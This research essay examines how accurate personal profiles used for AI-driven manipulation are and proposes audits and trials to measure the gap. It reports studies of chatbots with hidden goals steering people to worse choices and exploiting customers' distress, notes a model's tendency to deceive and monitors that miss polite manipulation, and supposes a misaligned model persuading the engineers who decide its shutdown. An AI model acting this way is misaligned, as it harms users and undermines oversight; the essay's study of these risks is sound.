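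Such a sender can even do without a profile, because the victims identify themselves by replying. Suppose that a fake debt adviser writes to 10,000 people, of whom 200 are in serious debt. If a quarter of those 200 and 1% of the others reply, the adviser hears from 50 people in serious debt and 98 others. About 34% of those who reply are in serious debt, compared with 2% of all recipients. That is a lift of 17, far higher than the brokers' labels achieved for common traits, and the adviser can ask those who reply for other details.

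Profiles still bring in more responses when they are made automatically. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searched the web for each target and wrote a profile and an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and inaccurate in 4%, which would give +0.84 in the calculation with G = L = 1. The participants had told the researchers their university and field, which made it easier to find the right person. Of the people who got the automated emails, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% for an email adapted from ordinary spam.

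That gap overstates what the profiles contributed. Human experts wrote a single email offering a research collaboration to a group of about 25 people, and it also got 54%. One well-chosen message for university people did as well as a separate message for each person, though in groups this small either figure could be off by almost 20 points. Automation was cheaper, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that it could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large.

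In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested personalised phishing emails on about 7,700 people, starting with only their email addresses. These emails drew between two and three times as many clicks as conventional phishing and cost almost nothing to write, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved.

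Choosing the wrong targets costs a scammer more when the fraud requires a conversation. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether language models will run a scam on an online marketplace, notes that the scammer pays for every exchange, including those with people who never send money. The scam is profitable only if exchanges are very cheap, most are with people who will pay, or each victim pays enough to cover the rest. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, a 2026 study of decoys that keep scammers talking, the scammer's average earnings fell as the share of decoys rose, but turned negative only when more than 55% of the contacts were decoys.

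Messages that miss their target can also hurt the sender later, if enough people report them. When Heiding and colleagues prepared their spam email, many email programs blocked the early versions, often because people had already reported the same text or links. Personalisation may weaken this defence, since every email is worded differently. It may also make people less likely to report an email. Among participants in Francia and colleagues' study who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% for the simplest emails to 28% for the most detailed, while the share who would only have deleted it rose from 14% to 20%.

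## What risk assessments assume about targeting

The danger of personalised manipulation depends partly on how much the manipulator knows about people and how often that information is right. AI companies, EU lawmakers and international experts have assessed or regulated manipulation by AI, but they mostly describe what a model could do to its user and give few details about where the manipulator's information comes from or how accurate it is.

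### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards before release. In the first version, from late 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

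OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It does not track persuasion or include it in its research categories, which are for possible severe risks that don't yet meet these criteria. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as influence operations.

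OpenAI did not say in its announcement which criterion persuasion fails to meet. It is most likely the last one, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. In the *Science* experiments, less than half of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. This reasoning does not apply well to fraud, because someone who has transferred their savings to a scammer often cannot get them back.

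Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or as part of its existing rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework and pointed out that other companies' frameworks did not cover it.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's risk documents in May 2026, when the company published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet new laws in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations and election interference, so OpenAI is picturing the manipulator as an organised campaign. The definition does not mention personal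 data. OpenAI describes tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

OpenAI's examples of severe harm are single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in losses. Manipulation that takes a little money from many people doesn't fit these examples well. If a million customers each lose $1,000, the total loss is $1 billion, but it is spread across a million incidents.

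OpenAI is changing its Preparedness Framework again. It began the rewrite in August after a model neared the critical threshold for hacking ability, and persuasion did not prompt the change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that makes severe harm more likely. Google classes this as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" who use a model's abilities. It thinks such a model needs only moderate protection against theft, partly because the harm would develop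 slowly and society could defend itself. The threshold does not depend on what the threat actor knows about the targets.

The test for this threshold doesn't seem to include personal data either. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 British participants. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while the others read flashcards with common arguments. Google compared how far people's opinions moved and whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but did no better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not come near the threshold.

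Google does not mention giving the chatbot any facts about the participants. Leaving them out may not have changed this result much, since personal data added only about 5% to the effect of a political conversation in the *Science* experiments. But the test does not cover an assistant that has talked to someone for months and remembers their worries.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google also ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Chatbots tried to change people's investment decisions and their choice of dietary supplements, among other things, and were least effective on health. Success in one area did not predict success in another. Jiang and colleagues cite another finding from this research, that how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.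 A company therefore cannot judge the danger by testing a model in one area or by counting its manipulative phrases.

Other developers assess the risk too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cybersecurity, among the abilities the company evaluates.

### EU rules and the international report

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulative AI since February 2025. One ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They cover anyone who sells, deploys or uses the system, including a company that manipulates its own customers.

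The Act sets no requirement for what the manipulator must know, but its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities assumes that the person really has the vulnerability. If a lender targets people whom a broker has wrongly listed as poor, there may be no economic weakness to exploit, although the ban on deceptive techniques could still apply. The Act does not list loneliness or grief as vulnerabilities, so a system that exploits them would have to fall under the ban on deceptive techniques to be prohibited.

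The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to the popular fear. It defines harmful manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of many people, or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot detect. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet this code, but the framework's definition of harmful manipulation leaves out personalised targeting.

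More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026. It covers manipulation among the malicious uses of AI. In their executive summary, the experts conclude that in experiments AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. They found documented cases of real-world manipulation with AI, but not widespread use.

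| Text | Who manipulates | What it assumes about personal data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's governance framework | Organised campaigns | Nothing stated |
| Google's safety framework | Threat actors who misuse a model | Nothing stated |
| EU AI Act | Anyone who sells, deploys or uses the system | Nothing stated, though one ban requires a real vulnerability |
| EU code of practice | Anyone whom a model helps to manipulate | Names personalised targeting, but no type of data |
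| International AI Safety Report, executive summary | Malicious users | Nothing stated |

None of these passages gives the level of accuracy a manipulator would need. A law can reasonably leave this out, because a ban should apply whether the manipulator had good data or was lucky. The omission matters more in a risk assessment, which has to estimate how likely the harm is. Readers have to assume a level of accuracy themselves, and for years many relied on one company's claims.

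### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's campaign in 2016. That year its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told an audience in New York that the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. The company also advertised that it had 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans.

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had collected the data through a personality quiz app. A few hundred thousand people installed the app, which also gathered data about their friends. Kogan used the quiz answers to train a model that predicted personality from Facebook Likes, much as Kosinski and his colleagues had done in 2013. Many people concluded that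 psychological targeting had helped decide the American election and the Brexit referendum.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated Cambridge Analytica for more than three years and examined 31 servers and about 300,000 documents. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported the findings to Parliament in October 2020. The company had mostly used widely available commercial software and data, and its claim to have 5,000 data points per person appeared to be an exaggeration. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of the people whose data it had used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of its own staff doubted the models and worried about its leaders' public statements. The ICO found no significant involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum beyond some early work with data from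 the UK Independence Party.

Kogan wrote to colleagues in 2018 that his predictions were six times as likely to get all five of a person's personality traits wrong as to get all five right. He had an interest in playing down the data's power. The meaning of the figure also depends on how many levels he divided each trait into. If he used only high and low, random guesses would get all five right as often as all five wrong, so his model would have been worse than chance. If he used three levels, random guesses would get all five wrong 32 times as often as all five right, so his model would have been clearly better than chance. Either way, a campaign could rarely have relied on the whole profile.

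The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 for its part in the misuse of data, but the evidence that Cambridge Analytica could sway voters came mostly from the company's own sales pitch. The ICO did not measure whether any ad changed a vote, so its findings do not prove that the campaign had no effect. They do show that the profiling lacked the accuracy that people who feared it had assumed.

### Is present targeting overrated?

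In the 2016 gender test, the broker with the widest reach had a prediction for 41% of the panel, and the brokers' label "male" was right about 42% of the time. A campaign buying data of that quality would have the right trait for about 17 people in 100. If a correct trait adds 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, the gain from personal data in the *Science* experiments, and a wrong or missing one has no effect, the average gain would be 0.07 points per person.

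Even this estimate is generous to targeting, because a wrong label usually weakens a message, and the chatbot in those experiments had much more information than a bought label provides. On these figures, a campaign that wants to change opinions should spend its money on a better argument for everyone rather than on targeting.

One reply is that these figures come from the worst data, cookie labels, and probably the hardest task, changing political opinions.

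A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If personal data moved 2% of people by 20 points and nobody else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what the researchers found. Williams and his colleagues trained models that learned to manipulate only the 2% of simulated users who were susceptible. An average alone cannot rule out that real people differ in the same way.

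There is some sign that people differ in how much AI advice changes their opinions. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after. The typical person's opinion barely moved, but the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Part of that spread is noise, since people rarely give the same rating twice.

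The case therefore holds well for campaigns that buy audience segments to change opinions, but it is much weaker for fraud, where a few victims can make a scheme profitable.

### Is coming targeting underrated?

Nearly all the accuracy figures for brokers and platforms are for data collected before people began confiding in chatbots. A chatbot company can now have what people themselves have said about their debts and fears, and a language model can read each user's history and write them a separate message at little cost.

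Large companies can also detect gains that are too small for researchers to find. Suppose 1% of people click on an ad, and a tailored version would raise this by a twentieth, to 1.05%. To detect the difference reliably, a tester would have to show each version to about 640,000 people. That is more than eight times the number of people in the whole *Science* study, but a platform with a billion users could run many such tests every day. If ten tests each found an improvement of this size, and the improvements compounded, clicks would rise by 63%.

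Companies also have a harmless reason to build the technology, because people like assistants that suit them. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should learn each user's preferences and keep adapting to them. One method stores a small set of adjustments to the model for each user. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on a benchmark of writing and classification tasks, and considers manipulation a manageable risk if companies apply the same safety limits to all users. But a system that learns which kind of explanation a user prefers may also learn which kind makes them agree.

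However, researchers have already tried better data, and it helped little. The chatbots in the *Science* experiments had people's own descriptions of their views, which is close to what a chat history would provide, and still gained less than half a point. If the strongest arguments for a policy are the same for most people, a longer chat history will not change them. Small improvements also tend to overlap, so ten gains of 5% would probably combine to much less than 63%.

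This reply is convincing for politics but weaker for sales, because a company sees at once whether someone has bought something, and a chatbot company also sees whether they come back. Nobody has published an experiment in which an assistant with memory tried to influence the same people over many months, so the size of the coming gain is unknown.

### Manipulation without a profile

Some researchers study manipulation that does not depend on how much the manipulator knows about a person beforehand. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with AI advisers based on GPT-4o, some of which had a hidden goal of steering people towards a worse option. Sabour and colleagues report that the advisers with a hidden goal raised the odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold,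 and that people still rated them as helpful.

Suppose 20 people in 100 would choose the worse option after talking to a neutral adviser. A fivefold increase in the odds would raise this to 56, and an eightfold increase to 67. Shen and colleagues report that advisers with only the hidden goal did nearly as well as those that also had explicit psychological strategies. The experiment was small and the participants had little to lose from a bad choice, so the effect on real decisions could be considerably weaker. But the effect measured in the experiment is far larger than anything personal data has added in the big political experiments.

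The comparison is not quite fair, because Sabour and his colleagues measured the whole effect of a manipulative adviser, while the 0.43 points are only what personal data added to an already persuasive chatbot. That difference also supports this third view, because if most of the effect comes from the adviser's position and hidden goal, an audit of profile accuracy measures the smaller part.

Shen and colleagues offer some support. They asked four language models to predict how far each of their 1,035 participants had changed their mind, first from a transcript of the conversation and then with the person's background and personality scores added. The predictions were moderately good, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, and adding the profile made little difference. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. However,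 the test measured how well models predict a change of mind, which is different from causing one. Some of the chatbots had also used the profile in the conversation, so the transcript already contained part of it.

The study is also relevant to OpenAI's plan to rely on monitoring. Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods for rating manipulative or persuasive language to the conversations. Eight of the nine resulting scores were unrelated to how far people's opinions moved, and the ninth was only weakly related. OpenAI may use better methods, but a monitor that checks for manipulative wording could miss a polite adviser who changes many people's opinions.

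The opposing argument is that knowledge of the person still matters even when nobody has bought it. A customer who tells a sales assistant that money is tight has supplied one accurate piece of a profile. A hidden goal also helps only someone whom people have asked for advice. The sender of an unwanted ad lacks that trust and must first find the right person and hold their attention. Profile accuracy therefore matters a great deal to outsiders, and much less to an adviser whom people already trust.

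### Four kinds of manipulator

The power of outside campaigns that buy audience segments, as in the Cambridge Analytica story, is overrated, except in the case of fraudsters. These campaigns have the least accurate data and little feedback on whether a message has changed anyone's mind. They can now write any number of messages with a language model, although some models will not help with the worst ones. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Google had found Gemini 3 Pro to be below its manipulation threshold, but that threshold concerns how well a model manipulates people, so a model can stay below it while refusing almost nothing.

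Platforms such as Facebook can target people more effectively than audits of their interest lists suggest, though they are better at selling things than at changing opinions. The frameworks from OpenAI and Google cover those companies' models, not platforms' ad systems. The AI Act could apply to a platform whose ad delivery exploits people's financial distress, but someone would have to show significant harm and link it to the system.

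Current assessments most clearly underrate the risk from chatbot operators, such as a shop with an assistant on its website or a developer whose own chatbot remembers its users. People tell these operators about their problems directly. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to push the business's hidden goal. When told that management and the legal team had approved the goal as company policy, the open models pushed it in 63% of replies, compared with 54% otherwise.

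An ordinary business with a sales target doesn't fit OpenAI's description of coordinated campaigns or Google's description of threat actors very well. The AI Act does cover it, but a court might not consider the $270 lost by the airline passenger who accepts a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund to be significant harm. If an airline did this to 100,000 passengers, they would lose $27 million in total, far below the $1 billion in OpenAI's example.

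A model pursuing its own goal is the hardest case to judge because there is so little evidence. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when it was not instructed to persuade anyone, though Google saw no sign that this made it more effective. Outside testers found that it had a substantial tendency to deceive in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its own situation.

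Both companies' frameworks treat a model with its own goals as a separate risk, which Google calls "misalignment" and OpenAI calls "loss of control". For this risk, they mainly assess whether a model can act on its own and evade oversight, not how well it can persuade people. Such a model might need to persuade only a few people, for example the engineers who decide whether to shut it down. If it worked with them every day and could read their messages, it would know them far better than any data broker does, and average profiling accuracy across millions of consumers would be no guide to the danger.

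## How to measure the gap between assumed and actual targeting

Risk assessments leave readers to guess how accurate a manipulator's information is. Replacing that guess with a figure would take an audit of how often profiles are right and a trial of how much more persuasive profiles of that accuracy make a message. Both would have to use the same design every year, because past audits differ too much to show a trend. For example, the 2014 and 2022 audits of Google's age labels treated blank entries differently.

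### One audit, repeated every year

The audit would start with a few thousand people drawn at random from the public. Each year they would answer the same questions about their age, job, debts, health worries and interests, before anyone looked at their profiles. The auditors would then collect what data brokers, platforms and chatbots had recorded or could infer about them. They would calculate base rates from the panel, so a lift of 2 would mean the same thing for a broker as for a chatbot.

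Auditors should report lift and coverage for each trait and each group of people. If a company's lift rises while its coverage falls, it has probably become more selective about whom it labels, whereas a rise in both means it knows more about people. An overall average could hide the most important changes, such as brokers getting better at labelling poorer people, whom they currently know least about.

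Auditors need a large panel to measure accuracy for rare traits. Suppose 5% of the public is in serious debt, and a broker labels 100 panel members as in serious debt, 20 of them correctly. The lift is 4, but with so few people the true lift could be between about 2.7 and 5.8. Recruiting extra people in serious debt would help, as long as the auditors corrected for it when calculating base rates.

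Official records can sometimes replace people's own answers. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) compares home sales in the files of two American property data brokers, Cotality and ATTOM, with administrative records from three jurisdictions. When a sale appeared in both, the prices differed substantially in only 1–2% of cases. But the brokers' files lacked 12–15% of the sales, and an auditor who checked only the matched records would not have found this gap. Brokers also sell data to one another, so several can have the same error. No official register lists who is lonely or anxious, so auditors would still need surveys for those traits.

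Ad delivery works without a platform's labels, so auditing the labels isn't enough. Researchers can also use test accounts to check which ads are delivered. Breuer, Becker and Hollick, in *Ad Personalization and Transparency in Mobile Ecosystems* (2026), created pairs of accounts in Apple's and Google's app stores. Typically, one account installed apps that signalled an interest and the other did not, then both visited the store at the same time. The researchers collected more than 4 million ads and recommendations from over 250 accounts. They rarely found targeted ads, but Google's app recommendations were highly personalised. They published their code, so another team could repeat the test to see whether ads have come to match interests more closely.

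For chatbots, volunteers could donate new conversations each year, and the auditors could have that year's leading model and an unchanged older model infer the volunteers' traits from them. If the new model was more accurate than the old one on the same conversations, models would have improved. If the old model was more accurate on this year's conversations than on last year's, people would be revealing more about themselves.

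### A trial with five groups

To test whether more accurate profiles make messages more persuasive, researchers would randomly assign people to five groups. One group would read the general message that did best in earlier tests. In the other four, a language model would write each person a message from a profile, always with the same instructions. The profile would come from the person's own answers in one group, from a data broker in another, and from a model that has read the person's chats in a third. In the last group, it would be the profile of another participant chosen at random.

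The last of these, the shuffled-profile control, shows how much of a gain comes from personal-sounding detail alone, because such detail may make a message livelier for any reader. Participants should answer the profile questions a few weeks before the trial, since being asked about debt could itself make an argument about debt more persuasive.

The realised share is the gain from a bought or inferred profile divided by the gain from a self-reported one, with both gains measured against the general message. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the message encourages people to save money. The profile records only the person's main worry, which is equally likely to be money, health, family or work.

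| Source of the profile (invented numbers) | Hit rate | Change of opinion, in points | Gain over the general message | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (general message) | – | 6.0 | – | – |
| The person's own answers | 100% | 7.0 | +1.0 | 100% |
| A model that read their chats | 80% | 6.6 | +0.6 | 60% |
| A data broker | 45% | 5.9 | −0.1 | −10% |
| Another participant | 25% | 5.5 | −0.5 | – |

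In this example, a campaign that bought the broker's data would do slightly worse than one that sent everybody the same message, while a chatbot company would get 60% of the gain that a perfect profile would give. The shuffled profiles are right for a quarter of people by chance and still lose half a point, so the gain from the other profiles depends on their accuracy.

Researchers can also check the audit and the trial against each other. In this example, a correct profile adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 1 point. If the audit showed that the model was right about 80% of people, the predicted gain would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which matches the trial result. If a real trial showed a much smaller gain than the audit predicted, the model might be right mostly about people whom fitted messages hardly affect.

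The realised share is meaningless when a correct profile produces no gain, as in Hackenburg and Margetts's test of false profiles, and unstable when the gain is small, so researchers should always publish the gains in points as well. It can also exceed 100%, because people do not always know or admit what sways them, and a model might detect it from their chats.

If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial needs about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of one point. Distinguishing a gain of 1.0 points from one of 0.6 takes about 39,000 per group. Researchers could save money by first comparing only general messages and messages based on self-reported profiles, on many topics. They could then run all five groups, with new participants, on the topics where a correct profile clearly helped.

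### Why counting manipulative phrases is not enough

A company might prefer a cheaper test that counts how often its model tries to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine Google studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people, which showed that such a count can mislead.

Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. A third of them read flashcards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal, and the rest to one that also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the investment task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, before and after the conversation. They could then stake a small bonus on their choice.

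In the policy conversations, the chatbot with manipulative instructions used at least one of these techniques in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the chatbot given only the goal. On most measures, both chatbots changed people's views and actions more than the flashcards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. In finance and health, the manipulative instructions helped on only some measures.

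Some techniques may backfire. Akbulut and colleagues found that people tended to change their minds less in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those that attacked outsiders. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt when somebody is already resisting. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so their warning about such counts rests mainly on one topic.

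Even so, a developer needs to measure what people in each country believe and do after talking to its model. Results in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results also depend on the message the chatbot is compared with. The health flashcards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the chatbots looked weakest on health.

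These experiments did not test whether personalisation made the model more effective at manipulation, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest testing it in future work. They have published their test materials, so other researchers could add the five groups to the same tasks.

### Donated data and requests to brokers

Both measurements require data from real people, and researchers have lost some of their old sources. X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

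Data donation is the most practical substitute. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people download the data a platform holds about them, and volunteers can pass it on to researchers. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) checked these downloads by having automated accounts browse TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for a month and comparing a log of their activity with what the platforms supplied. TikTok's downloads were complete and correct, but Instagram's and YouTube's lacked some of the activity.

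Instagram's record of watched posts covered at most two weeks, so an audit would need a new download every two weeks. TikTok and Instagram listed the interests they had inferred, but YouTube did not. None of the three explained why it collected each kind of data, how long it kept it or who else received it. A donated file may therefore list an inferred interest without indicating who uses it.

Data brokers are harder to audit this way. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one researcher used California's privacy law to request their own data from the brokers on the state's register. Of the 454 brokers the researcher could send a request to, 43% never answered. Most of the others replied that they held no data on the researcher, and only 22 supplied any.

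The requests took about ten hours. At that rate, a panel of 4,000 people would need about 40,000 hours, so an audit would have to concentrate on a few large brokers. Each request also gave the broker new personal details, because brokers ask for proof of identity. Seven wanted a full Social Security number, and another four wanted a cookie number that the researcher did not have. The cookie segments that were so inaccurate in the 2016 tests may therefore be especially hard to check this way.

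*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King et al., 2026) found that 43% of a sample of 250 brokers made it impossible for people to use all their legal rights. Only 9% of the 522 registered brokers had met all their duties to report the requests they received. Since August 2026, California's brokers have had to honour deletion requests that residents send to all of them through a single state platform, but the platform does not handle requests to see one's data. From 2028, brokers must also hire outside auditors every three years to check whether they obey the law, but the auditors need not check whether the data is accurate.

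Buying profiles is much easier than requesting them. *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) describes buying consumer records from three companies that sell the details of potential customers, such as people looking for insurance. None of the companies substantively checked the buyer. One supplied people's height and weight although its web form had never asked for them, so the figures either came from another broker or were placeholders. An auditor could test which by buying the records of consenting panel members.

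### What platforms disclose about their ads

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they see an ad. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El Fraihi et al., 2026) analysed 48,511 of these notices from users in Germany. On YouTube, 98.9% of the notices were generic, such as "Your activity". On Facebook and Instagram, about 99% were precise, but a notice that names only an age range and a country counts as precise.

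Ad explanations can also leave out the real reason. Benzaamia and colleagues ran 60 searches on YouTube from four profiles with different privacy settings and found 11 ads that all four received. YouTube listed search terms as a reason only for the profile with personalised ads and search history switched on. For the others, it listed only the time of day and general location, although the searches and ads were the same.

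The largest platforms must also publish a searchable repository of their ads and the targeting used for each. Of the targeting details that users saw in their notices, 46.5% were missing from Google's repository and 28.9% from X's. Meta's repository gives only location and demographic details such as age and gender. All three platforms attribute every targeting choice to the advertiser, even when experiments showed that the platform's own system had made it. The repositories are useful for finding out which ads ran, but paired test accounts are a better guide to who gets them and why.

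### Requests for platforms' internal data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms if they study "systemic risks" such as threats to elections or public health. For public data, they apply to the platform itself. According to a post on Axel Bruns's Snurblog, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

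Approved researchers may still not get the data they need. Democracy Reporting International (2025) reports that TikTok makes civil-society researchers work inside a closed system, where it checks every script and releases only totals. Meta similarly limits exports from its research interface to totals. An auditor has to compare each person's profile with that person's survey answers, and under these limits can do so only if the platform allows the answers to be brought into its system.

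An accuracy audit would mostly need data that is not public, such as predictions about individual users. Researchers apply to a national regulator for this data. The regulator of the platform's home country, usually Ireland, decides whether to send the platform a formal request, and the platform can then ask for changes. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Great Data Standoff* that researchers must specify the data they want without knowing what the platform holds.

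According to the European Commission (2026), regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. In September, Bruns (2026) summarised a talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had not yet approved any. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) discuss their own rejected application in *If at first you don't succeed* to help others avoid the same problems.

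According to Bruns, researchers have also asked for the results of the experiments that platforms constantly run on their users. These results might be the most valuable data, because a platform that has tested tailored ads against general ones already knows how much its ads gain from personalisation.

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services under the Act, classing it as a search engine. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the duties that come with this status, including yearly outside audits, an ad repository and data access for researchers. Platforms also publish their own risk assessments. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a searchable library of them, which would make it easy to check each year whether any platform states how accurate its targeting is.

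### Warning signs

The following observations should change how worried people are about personalised manipulation:

| What to watch | More concern | Less concern |
|---|---|---|
| Realised share in trials | Inferred profiles match self-reported ones on several topics | Inferred profiles add little even where self-reported ones clearly help |
| Gain from a correct profile | It grows when an assistant talks to the same people for months | It stays below half a point in politics and is small in sales too |
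| Yearly audits | Lift and coverage both rise for debt, illness or loneliness | Only labels for common traits improve |
| Trade in chat data | Companies sell traits derived from chats to third parties | Outside audits confirm that advertisers receive only totals |
| Sales assistants | New models use customers' troubles to push hidden goals | Most new models refuse, as GPT-6.1 Sol almost always did |

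The sale of traits derived from chats deserves the most attention, because it would quickly give outside campaigns information that only chatbot companies now have, even if AI didn't improve. A chatbot company that bought brokers' data would know something about new users before they typed anything, so trade in the other direction matters too. Brokers in California now have to declare whether they sell or share data with developers of generative AI, so the state's register could reveal this trade.

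### Risks of the research

A persuasion trial has to hide something from its participants, at least temporarily. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and non-profits in their studies, then told participants afterwards through a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. They consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so their experiments could only measure small, harmless decisions as a stand-in for serious ones. Trials with people in debt could avoid part of this problem by persuading them to do something useful, such as calling a free advice line, and would measure the gain from using a profile just as well.

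Researchers who want to buy participants' profiles should ask for consent to the purchase separately from consent to take part in the study. Participants should decide beforehand whether they want to see the result, since a label such as "pregnant" can upset people whether or not it is true. Buying profiles also gives money to the brokers under study. Donated chat histories can describe people who never agreed to anything, such as a depressed friend whom a participant asked a chatbot about.

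Publishing the results could help manipulators. If a trial found which message works best on lonely people, for example, they could copy it. Researchers could publish the design, the gains and the realised share, and show the most effective messages only to other researchers who need to check them.

Withholding everything would also do harm, because defenders need examples to learn from. For example, Jiang and colleagues trained programs to detect hidden business goals. When the training covered several styles of instruction instead of only open sales pitches, the programs ranked a pitch with a hidden goal above one without any goal 84% of the time, up from 53%. Jiang and colleagues plan to release their data and code, which probably carries little risk, since the data covers what assistants wrote but not which pitches worked on real customers.
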